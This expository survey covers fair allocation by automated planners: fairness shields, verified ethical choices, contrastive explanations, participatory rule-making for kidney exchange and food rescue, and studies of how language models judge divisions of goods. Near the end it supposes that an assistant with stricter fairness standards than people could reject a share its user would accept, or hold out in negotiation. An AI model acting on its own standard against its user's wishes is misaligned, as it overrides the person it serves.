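*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring tool with a language for stating fairness requirements concisely, and connects the tool to the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. This kind of monitor only issues warnings, so someone still has to act on them.

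### Shields that overrule decisions

A *shield* can change a decision before it takes effect. In Cano, Henzinger and colleagues' *Fairness Shields* (2024), a program recommends whether to accept or reject people from two groups, one at a time, for instance for jobs or loans. The shield receives each person's group, the recommendation and the penalty for changing it, and makes the final decision. It guarantees that after a fixed number of decisions, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is within a limit in every possible run, not just on average.

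The researchers compute the shield by working backwards from the last decision:

1. Give each possible final record a cost of zero if it is fair and an infinite cost if it is not.
2. For each earlier record and recommendation, compare the expected future cost of following the recommendation with that of changing it, including the cost of the change, and choose the cheaper option.
3. Repeat until the first decision.

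Any position from which the shield cannot guarantee a fair result has infinite cost, so the shield never enters one. In the warehouse, the dead end at (3, 3, 1) would have infinite cost, so the shield would send more of the ordinary jobs to the orange robot earlier in the day.

A record needs only four counts, the numbers of people accepted and rejected in each group. There are about 4.6 million such records for up to 100 decisions, compared with about 10⁶⁰ possible histories of 100 decisions. Computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second. The method also uses the probabilities of future recommendations, but an error in them makes the interventions less efficient without affecting the guarantee.

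Without shields, the classifiers in the experiments broke the limit on acceptance rates in 44% of cases. They broke a limit on *equal opportunity*, which compares acceptance rates only among people who deserve acceptance, in 65%. With shields, they never broke either limit. Enforcing the limit on acceptance rates often reduced accuracy only slightly, but for equal opportunity the loss exceeded 50% on some German credit data. This is probably because the shield must decide before anyone knows who would repay, and its guarantee has to hold in every possible case.

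A guarantee that a policy is fair in each period does not guarantee that it is fair over all periods combined. Suppose one person from group A and nine from group B apply in the first month, and the bank rejects them all. In the second month, nine from A and one from B apply, and the bank accepts them all. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal in each month, but over both months they are 90% for A and 10% for B.

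Cano and colleagues prove their guarantees for repeated periods only under conditions on how many people from each group apply. One type of shield recalculates at the start of each period, taking past decisions into account. It kept every test run fair, although its condition held in only about half of the equal-opportunity runs. Another type keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band. It stops intervening when its condition fails, so only 83% of runs were fair for acceptance rates and 56% for equal opportunity. A buyer should therefore ask how often the conditions hold in practice.

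These shields do nothing until the limit is at risk and then overrule a decision with certainty. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) propose shields that intervene at random, with a probability that rises as the record becomes less fair. Suppose a website should show two companies' advertisements equally often but selects company A 65% of the time. To reach 50% in the long run, the shield must replace 3/13, or about 23%, of A's advertisements, which is 15% of all decisions. The shield does not intervene when A's share is at a chosen resting point. If that point were 50%, A's share would settle somewhere between 50% and 65%, so the designer has to set the resting point below 50%.

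Energy shields offer a safety guarantee and a liveness guarantee, a standard distinction in verification. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, such as A's share leaving the range from 40% to 60% after a starting period. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the share converging to 50%. The safety guarantee holds only with high probability, and it relies on a weak general bound. For this target and range, the probability of being outside the range after t decisions is at most 2e^(−t/3200), which falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The researchers therefore calculate the exact probability for the early decisions and use the bound for the rest.

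In tests on three standard datasets, with 500 decisions per run, the final gap between groups averaged 2.6 percentage points with energy shields and 7.2 with the earlier shields that recalculate each period. The energy shields changed more decisions, about 25 per run compared with about six for the earlier shields.

The starting period is partly a moral choice, because the safety guarantee does not cover anyone who applies during it. Some starting period is unavoidable. After four applicants, for example, the acceptance rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so no shield could keep it between 60% and 70%. Shields also correct group totals by overruling decisions about individuals, so two equally qualified applicants can get different answers because of who applied before them or, with an energy shield, because of a random draw.

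### Verifying an ethical choice

Researchers have also tried to verify programs that choose plans on ethical grounds. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues prove that a program always chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". In one test, an uncrewed aircraft must make an emergency landing. Its principles, from most to least important, are to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. The researchers ran a *model checker*, which examines every possible execution of a program, on every combination of four landing sites. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on an empty road only if no empty field was available.

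Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, divide such proofs into those showing that a program applies its ethical theory correctly and those showing that it makes the right choice in scenarios where people already know what that is. A program can pass the first test and fail the second, as did a smart home that Dennis and Fisher were developing.

The home followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harm as a means to a good end. Its designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out after dark, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Using electricity, a small harm, was therefore a means to saving lives, so the program ruled out the evacuation. It applied the principle correctly, and each rule in the model looked reasonable. The researchers at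 first disagreed about how to fix the problem. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on rather than a step towards the evacuation.

Values that depend on the situation need more checks. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues let a program switch values with the context, such as between day and night, and use model checking to verify that every setting preserves the values that matter most to stakeholders. A hospital whose robots may ignore workload limits during urgent deliveries could use the same approach to check that no setting removes the porters' rest breaks.

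### What is easy to prove, and what people mean

Rules about small whole numbers are the easiest to prove, but they may miss much of what people care about. The two-job rule, for instance, ignores how heavy each job is. A rule that counts energy instead is harder to prove because there are far more combinations to check. If each of three robots can use up to 12 units, measured in hundredths of a unit, there are about 1.7 billion combinations of energy use. Nash welfare over an unlimited period is harder still, because the totals it multiplies have no upper limit.

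If an employer promises only that workloads will even out in the long run, no finite record can show a breach, because they could still even out later. A worker who wants to hold the employer to account is better off with a rule that sets a deadline, even if that rule is cruder.

Learned policies are harder still to verify. Dennis and Fisher write that formal verification of systems that learn ethical behaviour purely from data may currently be out of reach, which leaves less formal methods such as testing. Shields avoid part of this problem because the shield makes the final decision, so a proof about it holds whatever the learned policy recommends. But a shield can enforce only requirements that its designers have already written in terms of things it can count.

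Every proof in this section also holds only for the model it uses. If the warehouse model assumes that jobs never fail, a proof of the two-job rule does not cover a day when the green robot's motor overheats. A modeller can reduce the risk of such gaps by comparing the model with records of what the robots did.

The modeller can borrow the scenario tests to check whether the formula captures fairness, which records cannot show. This involves collecting cases in which the people affected agree on the answer and checking whether the formula gives the same one. One case could be the rota that gives one nurse all the night shifts. A two-shift version of the rule would fail this test because it depends only on total numbers of shifts.

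## Explaining a fair plan to the people it affects

A company may be satisfied with a proof that its planner follows a fairness rule, but a worker with four jobs still wants to know why a colleague has only two. *Interpretability* here means that the people a plan affects can see why they received their shares and can contest them.

Some allocation rules are simple enough to understand without an explanation. If people take turns choosing jobs, anyone who watches can tell who got what and why. An optimized plan usually needs a separate explanation, produced after the planner has finished, and that explanation can be wrong or misleading even when the plan is fair.

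### Asking for a different plan

People mostly question a plan by comparing it with something else. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 participants videos of plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and about 90% of all the questions asked why the plan contained one thing rather than another. An answer to such a question is a *contrastive explanation*, and a program can produce one in four steps:

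1. Turn the questioner's alternative into a constraint.
2. Add the constraint to the planning task and run the same planner again.
3. Compare the two plans. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) lists the actions that stay, the actions removed, the actions added and the difference in cost.
4. Let the person ask again, until they accept the explanation or prefer one of the new plans.

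For fairness, the comparison should also include everyone's share. Suppose three people, blue, green and orange, take over the warehouse robots' eight jobs. The planner minimizes the distance they walk plus 2 for each unit of gap between the largest and smallest number of jobs. Blue asks, "Why did I get four jobs when orange got two?" The planner might find these plans:

| Added constraint | Jobs (blue, green, orange) | Distance | Gap | Score |
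|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original plan) | 4, 2, 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| Blue does at most three jobs | 3, 3, 2 | 15 | 1 | 17 |
| Blue and orange do equally many | 2, 4, 2 | 14 | 2 | 18 |

Limiting blue to three jobs adds 3 units of walking and reduces the gap by 1, which the planner values at only 2 units of walking. Blue can now argue that the distances are wrong, that its four jobs are heavier than the count suggests, or that the weight of 2 is too low. With any weight above 3, the (3, 3, 2) plan would have scored better than the original.

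The last row shows the effect of translating the question incorrectly. If the program translates blue's question as a request for the same number of jobs as orange, it reports that green would have to do four instead. Blue might then drop the complaint without learning about the (3, 3, 2) plan.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023), Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues also keep the alternative close to the original plan, which makes the explanation shorter. They then list what each person would gain or lose. In their example, Alice asks why her bed is not in a shared storage room. Including it would mean removing Bob's bed, which is worth 4 to him, while hers is worth 2 to her.

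Choosing the alternative with the fewest changes can overstate the cost of a request. If the plan closest to blue's original cost 18 and the best alternative cost 15, an explanation based on the closest plan would double the apparent cost of blue's request, from 3 extra units to 6. In Zehtabi and colleagues' vehicle-routing tests, prioritizing few changes and prioritizing quality gave the same quality and explanation length in only 9 of 100 cases. If the planner does not guarantee optimal plans, blue's request can also lead it to an alternative that costs less and is fairer than the original, which the company should then use.

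Sometimes no plan meets the added constraint. If the workers ask why they did not get one hammer job each, a useful answer identifies the conflict: each hammer job needs a hammer, there are only two hammers, and nobody can put one down. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) use a solver to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints, meaning that dropping any one would remove the conflict. They then use a language model to describe the conflict in words. They warn that a language model without the solver may wrongly classify an alternative as impossible. In their tests on project schedules and university degree plans, explanations built from the solver's output contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors.

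A planner can also answer someone who questions an allocation by showing how colleagues would respond to the change that person proposes. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, simulate a negotiation that starts from the questioner's proposal and uses everyone's actual costs. It ends in an allocation that everyone would accept but that is no better for the questioner than the original. In a study with 38 students and another with 40, most participants judged the program's allocation fair. Those in the first study who disagreed rated three explanations from 1 to 5. A bare statement that the others would refuse scored 4.5 and 4.4 in the two scenarios for being easy to understand, but only 2.33 and 2.8 for being convincing, compared with 4 and 4.4 for the simulated negotiation.

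Few participants gave these ratings, because most had accepted the allocation. The method also counts an allocation as fair if everyone would accept it after bargaining. A worker in a weak bargaining position might accept a bad share. The explanation would then correctly show that the worker could not have bargained for a better one.

### Explaining the principle behind a plan

Blue cannot tell from comparing costs which moral principle the planner follows, if any. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for a user to question a plan under a chosen principle. The choices are deontological, utilitarian and "do no harm" principles, which are versions of three of Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's moral tests for plans.

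The simpler kind of explanation gives the reasons for a verdict. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is enough to make the plan impermissible, so naming one explains the verdict. But removing only that one would not fix the plan, so the program can list both.

To get a contrastive explanation, the user asks "Why A rather than B?" and selects a principle. The program then adds B and the principle to the planning task. To enforce the deontological principle, it deletes every bad action. To enforce "do no harm", it records each harm an action causes and requires that none remain when the plan ends. If no plan satisfies both B and the principle, the program plans for B alone and explains why the result is impermissible.

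Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a robot's judgements. They recruited 300 participants online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read the robot's verdict on pulling the lever in the trolley problem, with one of six explanations. They then predicted its verdict on pushing a man off a bridge to save five others. People who had read a utilitarian explanation thought it more likely that the robot would approve of pushing than people who had read either of the other two kinds. Making the explanation contrastive, by adding a verdict on the alternative action, had no significant effect.

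This test is more demanding than asking people whether they liked the explanation, because a prediction can be wrong. But it covered only one pair of simple dilemmas, and someone can perfectly predict what a principle would decide while rejecting the principle.

The same method could use a principle that compares people's shares. If blue asked about the (4, 2, 2) plan under the rule of minimizing the largest load, the program would find the (3, 3, 2) plan and report that the original breaks the rule. Blue could then challenge the planner's objective as well as the figures.

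### Justifying a division by its properties

An explanation can also show that a division follows from conditions that the parties already accept. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey, describes how Nizri and colleagues did this for the *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a joint cost or benefit. It is the only method that always meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
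- Parties who contribute equally get equal shares.
- A party that adds nothing to the total gets a share of zero.
- If the problem is the sum of several smaller problems, each party's share is the sum of its shares in those. This is called *additivity*.

Additivity makes short explanations possible. Suppose two customers split the cost of one delivery trip along a single road. One lives 4 units from the depot and the other lives 1 unit farther on, so the trip costs 5. Both need the first 4 units, so they pay 2 each. Only the second customer needs the last unit and pays for it alone, so the shares are 2 and 3. Both customers can check this reasoning themselves. Nizri and colleagues also broke problems into smaller ones and explained each in turn. According to the survey, this convinced participants that the division was fair.

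This explanation will not convince someone who rejects one of the conditions. The second customer may think that nobody should pay more for living farther away and propose that each pay 2.5. The first customer would then be paying towards a stretch of road they do not need, which the third condition rules out. The two customers know exactly what they disagree about, but the mathematics does not resolve their disagreement.

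Conditions that many allocations satisfy explain even less. When Ann gets the inherited car, for example, EF1 allows Ben to get either one bicycle or both, so telling him that the allocation is EF1 does not explain why he got only one.

### What people perceive as fair

An explanation can be correct and still miss what bothers the person who asked. Telling Ben that he would not want Ann's bundle does not help if his complaint is that Ann is better off than he is. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, use an example to separate envy from inequality. Three people have goods that they value at 45, 40 and 45, and there are 5 units of money to hand out. The third person values the first person's good at 50, and so envies the first. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone's total to 45, but the third still envies the first. Giving it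 to the third removes that envy but makes the totals 45, 40 and 50.

The 204 participants, mostly students, bargained by computer in groups of two or three over objects that had a different value for each of them. In one set of problems, pairs could choose an efficient division with payoffs that differed by 1 or another with payoffs that differed by 17. When the nearly equal division left one person envious and the other division did not, 62 of the 70 pairs that reached agreement chose the nearly equal one, and four chose the envy-free one. When the nearly equal division was also envy-free, 66 of 70 chose it and nobody chose the other. Equality therefore affected their choices much more than freedom from envy did. Participants kept the money they earned from the objects but not the objects themselves, so the experiment may understate how much people mind envy over things they will use.

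*Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) describes a simple procedure that fits how people bargain. Under this procedure, people start from the most equal division, look for a change that benefits someone and harms nobody, and accept it if it does not create too much inequality. For people who reason this way, a good explanation would start from the most equal division and justify each departure from it.

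What people can see also affects how fair a division seems. In *Hide, Not Seek*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022) asked 360 people to imagine being pirates dividing treasure. Each participant could keep a bundle or swap it for someone else's. One group saw everything in EF1 allocations. A second group saw allocations in which one or two goods might be hidden, chosen so that nobody would envy what remained visible. The second group swapped 17% as often as the first.

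Part of that difference is justified, because some of the second group's allocations were completely envy-free. But even when another pirate's bundle was worth more, the second group swapped only about 35% as often. Hiding goods also caused the opposite mistake. Participants in the second group who already had the most valuable bundle gave it up about 4.5 times as often as people who saw every good in allocations that met a stricter version of EF1. Hiding goods made the allocations seem fairer overall by making them harder to judge, and the second group also found the task harder and took longer.

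A later experiment suggests that openness can help too. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, showed 150 people divisions of ten goods among four pirates. Participants accepted their own shares more often when they could see everyone's bundles, but less often when they could also see how much the others valued them. The wording of the question also mattered, as people were more likely to call a share acceptable than to turn down a swap. The study included proportional allocations, in which everyone gets at least a quarter of the total by their own valuation. Envy-free allocations clearly outscored these only when the question was about swapping.

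In that experiment, participants made selfish swaps less often when they knew more about how much the others valued the goods. Listing a colleague's losses in an explanation, as Zehtabi and colleagues do, may therefore make people more considerate as well as better informed. But it also exposes private information, and Zehtabi and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred explanations that used only public facts.

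Whether a plan seems fair can also depend on who is judging it. Participants in the bakery study by Chang and colleagues did not reliably agree with its first fairness measure. In an earlier study cited there, people judging such a team from outside, as a supervisor would, agreed with a simpler measure based on the workers' abilities. Managers who test an explanation on themselves may therefore learn little about how their staff will take it. Who makes the assignment may matter less, since Chang and colleagues also cite a study that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between human and automated allocators.

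### Simple rules against optimized plans

Taking turns sometimes gives the best result as well as the simplest explanation. With the lamp, rug, desk and sofa from the envy-cycle example, Ann would pick the sofa, Ben the lamp, Ann the rug and Ben the desk. This allocation has the highest Nash welfare, and Ann and Ben can find it without a solver.

Letting people pick in turn can waste almost half of the benefit. Suppose Ann values a piano at 10 and a boat at 9, while Ben values the piano at 10 and has no use for the boat. If Ann picks first, she takes the piano, and the total value is 10. An optimized allocation gives Ann the boat and Ben the piano, for a total of 19. But Ann gets the boat because Ben does not want it, which she cannot check from her own preferences. In a plan for 50 people, the reason for one person's share may depend on everyone else's preferences, routes and tools. A contrastive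 explanation shows the effect of one change, but it does not make the whole calculation easier to check.

More sophisticated methods do not necessarily seem fairer to the people who receive the shares. The 2025 paper by Hosseini and colleagues summarizes experiments by Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin in which people did not find the results of complex procedures fairer or more satisfying than those of simple turn-taking. But in other experiments the paper cites, people who read descriptions of the procedures tended to choose the more sophisticated ones.

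A planner can also be designed to make its plans easy to understand. Habibian and Losey designed robot teams to be *legible*, so that people could work out each robot's role by watching. People who watched videos of the teams predicted how subtasks were divided more accurately for these teams than for teams designed only for efficiency.

For many workplaces, the best compromise is probably to set a simple limit and optimize within it. If nobody may do more than three of the eight jobs, the planner returns the (3, 3, 2) plan. The workers walk 15 units instead of 12, or 25% more, but anyone can check that the plan meets the limit by counting jobs. The routes still determine who gets only two jobs, so that choice may need an explanation, though it makes a difference of only one job.

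### When an explanation stops a justified complaint

Critics can argue that explanations help employers more than workers, because they make people accept bad shares without improving them. Zehtabi and colleagues' main study provides some support. They gave 207 computer science students deliberately unfavourable results in four kinds of problem and asked them to rate how much they wanted to complain, from 1 to 5. In the task-allocation problem, the average was 3.82 before any explanation. Nobody's share improved afterwards, but the average was 2.67 among those who learned how much total quality their alternative would lose and 2.89 among those who saw the full list of changes. It was 4.00 among those who read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated".

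One reply is that the participants responded to reasons, since the apology did not reduce their desire to complain. The explanations were also true, and the results were the best available for the planner's stated aim. Participants still did not think they had done well, as average satisfaction stayed below 3 out of 5 in all four problems. Someone who learns that a colleague would lose much more than they themselves would gain from a better share may reasonably decide not to complain.

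That reply is partly right, but the study could not show whether people can tell a good reason from a bad one, because nobody received a persuasive explanation for a plan that was unfair by an agreed standard. A true explanation can also fail to address fairness. If the planner's objective ignores fairness, "your alternative would lower the total" is accurate whenever the planner has overloaded someone to save a little walking. A better experiment would mix fair and unfair plans, explain all of them truthfully, and measure whether complaints fall only for the fair ones, counting a drop in complaints about unfair plans as a failure.

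Another experiment suggests that people want influence more than information. Lee and colleagues found in 2019 that people saw an online tool's allocation as fairer when they could change it, but not when they received explanations of the procedure and outcome. Hosseini and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that this may partly reflect people's tendency to value what they have helped to make. The result therefore does not prove that the changed allocations were fairer. Still, an explanation is much more useful to blue if the company must replan when blue shows that a distance is wrong.

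## Whose idea of fairness the system follows

A company may write a fairness rule into its planner, verify that the planner follows the rule and explain each plan to its staff. It may then conclude that the system is *aligned* with the staff, meaning that it acts on their values. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The people affected share a notion of fairness.
2. The company can state that notion formally.
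3. The information that people give the system is true.
4. The system optimizes what the company stated.

Any of the four can fail, but if they all hold, the system will produce what the staff consider fair, as far as the available options allow.

### Disagreement about what is fair

People disagree about what is fair even in small allocation problems. In one question from Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire, three people share four goods. One division gives each person a value of 45. Another gives them values of 47, 48 and 43 and leaves nobody envious. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) report in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* that 26.2% of respondents chose the first division, 26.2% chose the second, and the rest proposed other divisions.

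The same thing happens with real tasks. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which some groups wanted tasks assigned at random, others wanted everyone's preferences met to a similar degree, and others also wanted equal working time. It also describes software for setting school start times in Boston. The developers had tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected, and the city never adopted the software.

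Often the designer chooses the idea of fairness by default. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022) observe in *SCALES* that policymakers may disagree about which principle applies and may not foresee its consequences. In their example, a government deciding who gets subsidized health care could require that gender make no difference to the decision, that men and women benefit equally on average, or that gender matter only through its effect on health. If an expensive illness is more common among women, the third rule allows women to receive more and the second does not. Lee and colleagues think that designers can reasonably decide alone when the aim is uncontroversial, such as shortening trips, and when people already trust the organization.

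A law has an authority that a designer lacks, and it binds even employers who would rather not consult their staff. But legislators write for thousands of workplaces, so they tend to set minimums and procedures, such as the EU's disclosure requirements for work platforms.

Voting can produce a more specific answer. Suppose Ann ranks equal jobs first, equal effort second and a lottery third, while Ben ranks equal effort first, the lottery second and equal jobs third. Under the *Borda count*, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Equal effort wins with 3 points, against 2 for equal jobs and 1 for the lottery. Without the lottery, the other two would tie. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the result by including an option that neither voter ranks first.

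Other voting rules also have defects. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet three modest conditions at once. The conditions are that no single voter dictates the result, that the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. A more practical worry is that a majority can vote for a rule that gives the unpleasant work to everyone else.

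Participation goes further than a vote because the people affected help to build the rule. But the label covers very different practices. A company that says it involved its stakeholders may have given them some control or only sent them a survey. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) criticizes the field for lacking shared principles.

### Asking the public about kidneys

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested one way to turn public judgments into a matching rule. They first asked 100 people online to name four patient characteristics that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Respondents listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Behaviour that affects health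 came second, and general health third.

Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in these three respects. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Each participant judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients. The young, otherwise healthy light drinker was chosen in 94.0% of their comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4%.

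To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each kind of patient i a score pᵢ such that the probability of choosing i over j is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The top patient scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the first about 81% of the time. The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over another, so a score about four times as high does not mean that a transplant is worth four times as much. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the matching with the highest total score among those that achieve it.

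In 20 simulations of five years of matching, every kind of patient had about a 62% chance of a match when the scores were not used. Using the scores left the overall rate unchanged, but the most favoured patients got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match.

Replacing the original scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, gave nearly the same results. The program would still make some choices differently. Between the first- and last-ranked patients and the second- and third-ranked ones, it would choose the first pair under the original scores (1.003 to 0.339) and the second pair under the even weights (1.997 to 1.993). Such differences evidently had little effect overall. This makes an exchange's task easier, because it is easier to find out how people rank patients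 than how strongly they prefer one to another.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these particular weights. Patients, donors and surgeons had no say in them, and each characteristic had only two possible values. A larger survey would fix those problems, but it could not settle whether a hospital ought to hold past drinking against a patient, because a majority can agree on a judgment that is unfair to the few people it affects.

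### Asking the people who run a food service

Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. The study's 23 participants were three staff members, six donors, eight people from recipient organizations and six volunteers, with one couple counted as a single volunteer.

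Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty rate, time since the last donation and other factors. A program used the answers to learn a scoring formula for each participant. Participants who stayed with the project also wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. Of the 15 who finished, ten said the learned formula represented them better than the rule they had written.

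For each donation, every participant's chosen model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, on average giving staff 46%, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three staff members and eight recipients, each staff member has about five times as much influence as each recipient. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organizations and makes the final decision.

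The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index of donations fell from 68 under the staff's decisions to 42 under the algorithm, where 0 means every organization gets the same number and 100 means one gets everything. Picking recipients at random gave 32, so the lower index alone does not show that the participants' values helped. The change in who received food is better evidence. The median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median trip shortened from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Real trips might be longer, since the simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers face.

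The people who eat the food had no vote and did not help define need, although they have the most at stake in that definition. Staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually know nothing about how the food reaches them, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Those are understandable reasons for a first study.

Participation also revealed disagreements. All participants said the process made the algorithm and the organization seem fairer. Yet one volunteer trusted the organization less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors she cared about most.

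### Needs that are hard to measure, and false reports

The food algorithm estimates need from the poverty rate, typical income and access to fresh food in a recipient's neighbourhood. One participating food pantry served 500 people a month in an area with a poverty rate of 5%. People who rely on a pantry are probably much poorer than their neighbours, so the algorithm may underestimate their need.

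Contribution is no easier to measure than need. Balakrishnan and colleagues express the principle of reward in proportion to contribution as a limit on

(benefit to i / contribution of i) − (benefit to j / contribution of j)

for every pair of people. Their framework assumes that each person's contribution is already recorded as a number. A hospital that used the formula would still have to decide whether a nurse's contribution includes calming a frightened patient. Claims that come from a promise or a past wrong may not be in the data at all.

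A planner can ask people what they need, but they may then gain by exaggerating. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better with a false report than with a true one, whatever the others report. In the earlier example of the piano and the boat, Ann values them at 10 and 9, and Ben values only the piano, also at 10. A planner that maximizes total reported value therefore gives Ann the boat and Ben the piano. If Ann instead reports that the piano is worth 11 to her and the boat nothing, the planner gives her the piano, because that yields a reported total of 11 rather than 10. Ann gains 1 and Ben loses 10. The planner has still maximized the reported total, but the true total has fallen from 19 to 10.

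Letting Ann pick first is strategyproof when each person gets one item, because she can do no better than take what she wants most, and Ben gets what is left. But Ann then takes the piano, so the rule removes the reason to lie without recovering the lost benefit. If people take turns picking several items, the rule may no longer be strategyproof, because Ann may gain by leaving her favourite until later when she knows that Ben does not want it.

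Some fairness rules make lying more attractive. Maximin directs benefits to whoever seems worst off, so it rewards people for understating how well off they are.

Lee and colleagues consider manipulation unlikely in their system, because each participant's model is one among many and affects a long series of unpredictable decisions. This argument is convincing for any single donation but less so for lasting characteristics. A pantry in a very poor area could put all its weight on the poverty rate and gain slightly in almost every vote, though with about 3% of the votes it would not gain much. The researchers leave the question to future field tests.

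Improving the second premise can therefore weaken the third. A recipient cannot easily falsify a census figure, but the figure may miss what its clients need. The recipient's own account can capture that need but is easy to exaggerate. An organization could use official figures by default and let recipients submit evidence, which staff would need time to check.

### Language models that divide goods

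An ordinary planner has a stated objective, though it sometimes meets that objective in unintended ways, such as by padding workloads. Someone who asks a language model to "divide these fairly" may state no objective at all. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that people who delegate decisions like this cannot specify their preferences for every case in advance, so the model's own tendencies shape the result. Those tendencies also change with how the options are presented.

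Hosseini and Khanna gave ten problems from Herreiner and Puppe's questionnaire to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model 100 times per problem for the fairest division. These are the results for one problem with three people and four goods:

| Values of the three shares | People who proposed it | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | 32.6% | GPT-4o once in 100 answers, the others never |
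| 48, 60, 52 | 28.1% | Commonest answer of GPT-4o (43%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%) |
| 48, 40, 52, with one good thrown away | 18.4% | Commonest answer of Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| 48, 20, 97 | 7.9% | Commonest answer of Llama 3 70B (69%) |

The models' answers clearly differed from people's, but that is not always a fault. The most common human answer, 45 each, involves levelling down, because everyone would be better off with 48, 60 and 52. Llama's usual answer is much harder to defend as fair, since it leaves one person with 20 and another with 97.

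When the models could instead choose from a list of possible divisions for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected the equal one more than 80% of the time, but Gemini and Llama still almost never did. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models tended to give goods one by one to people who valued them highly, a procedure that rarely leads to equal shares. GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have failed to find the equal division rather than rejected it. For these two models, a program that listed the possible divisions first might have changed the outcome more than any instruction about values.

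Some answers depended on morally irrelevant details. In another problem, with a fixed answer format, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same division 99 times out of 100. After the researchers shuffled the order of the goods, it gave that division seven times.

All four models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the pirate questions that 150 people had answered in the earlier experiment on full and partial information. The main comparison covered Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model judged whether its share of the treasure was acceptable or whether it would rather swap.

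The models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate and the much smaller Phi-4 the highest, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, reached 61%. No model could have matched everyone, since people often disagreed about the same question, but most of the models also applied a stricter standard than people did. For comparable allocations, people accepted 80% of shares when they saw only their own bundle and 86% when they saw everyone's, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33% and 19%, respectively.

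Every model also accepted more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. Some people gave up value to help another pirate, which most of the models never did.

An assistant that behaves this way could turn down a share that its user would gladly have accepted. It could also get the user a better share by holding out. The experiment cannot show which would happen, because nobody in it negotiated. Most of the human answers came from the United States and Canada.

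Models that divide goods among others may lean the opposite way. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to a simulated community. Most favoured total productivity and accepted severe inequality, and their strategies changed easily under social pressure or limits on answer length. Neither study shows that language models in general are strict or lax about fairness. Han and colleagues studied the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard they applied depended largely on the question. The models often checked whether a share was proportional or envy-free when asked if it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked whether to swap. A developer who words the question is therefore choosing a fairness rule, perhaps without noticing.

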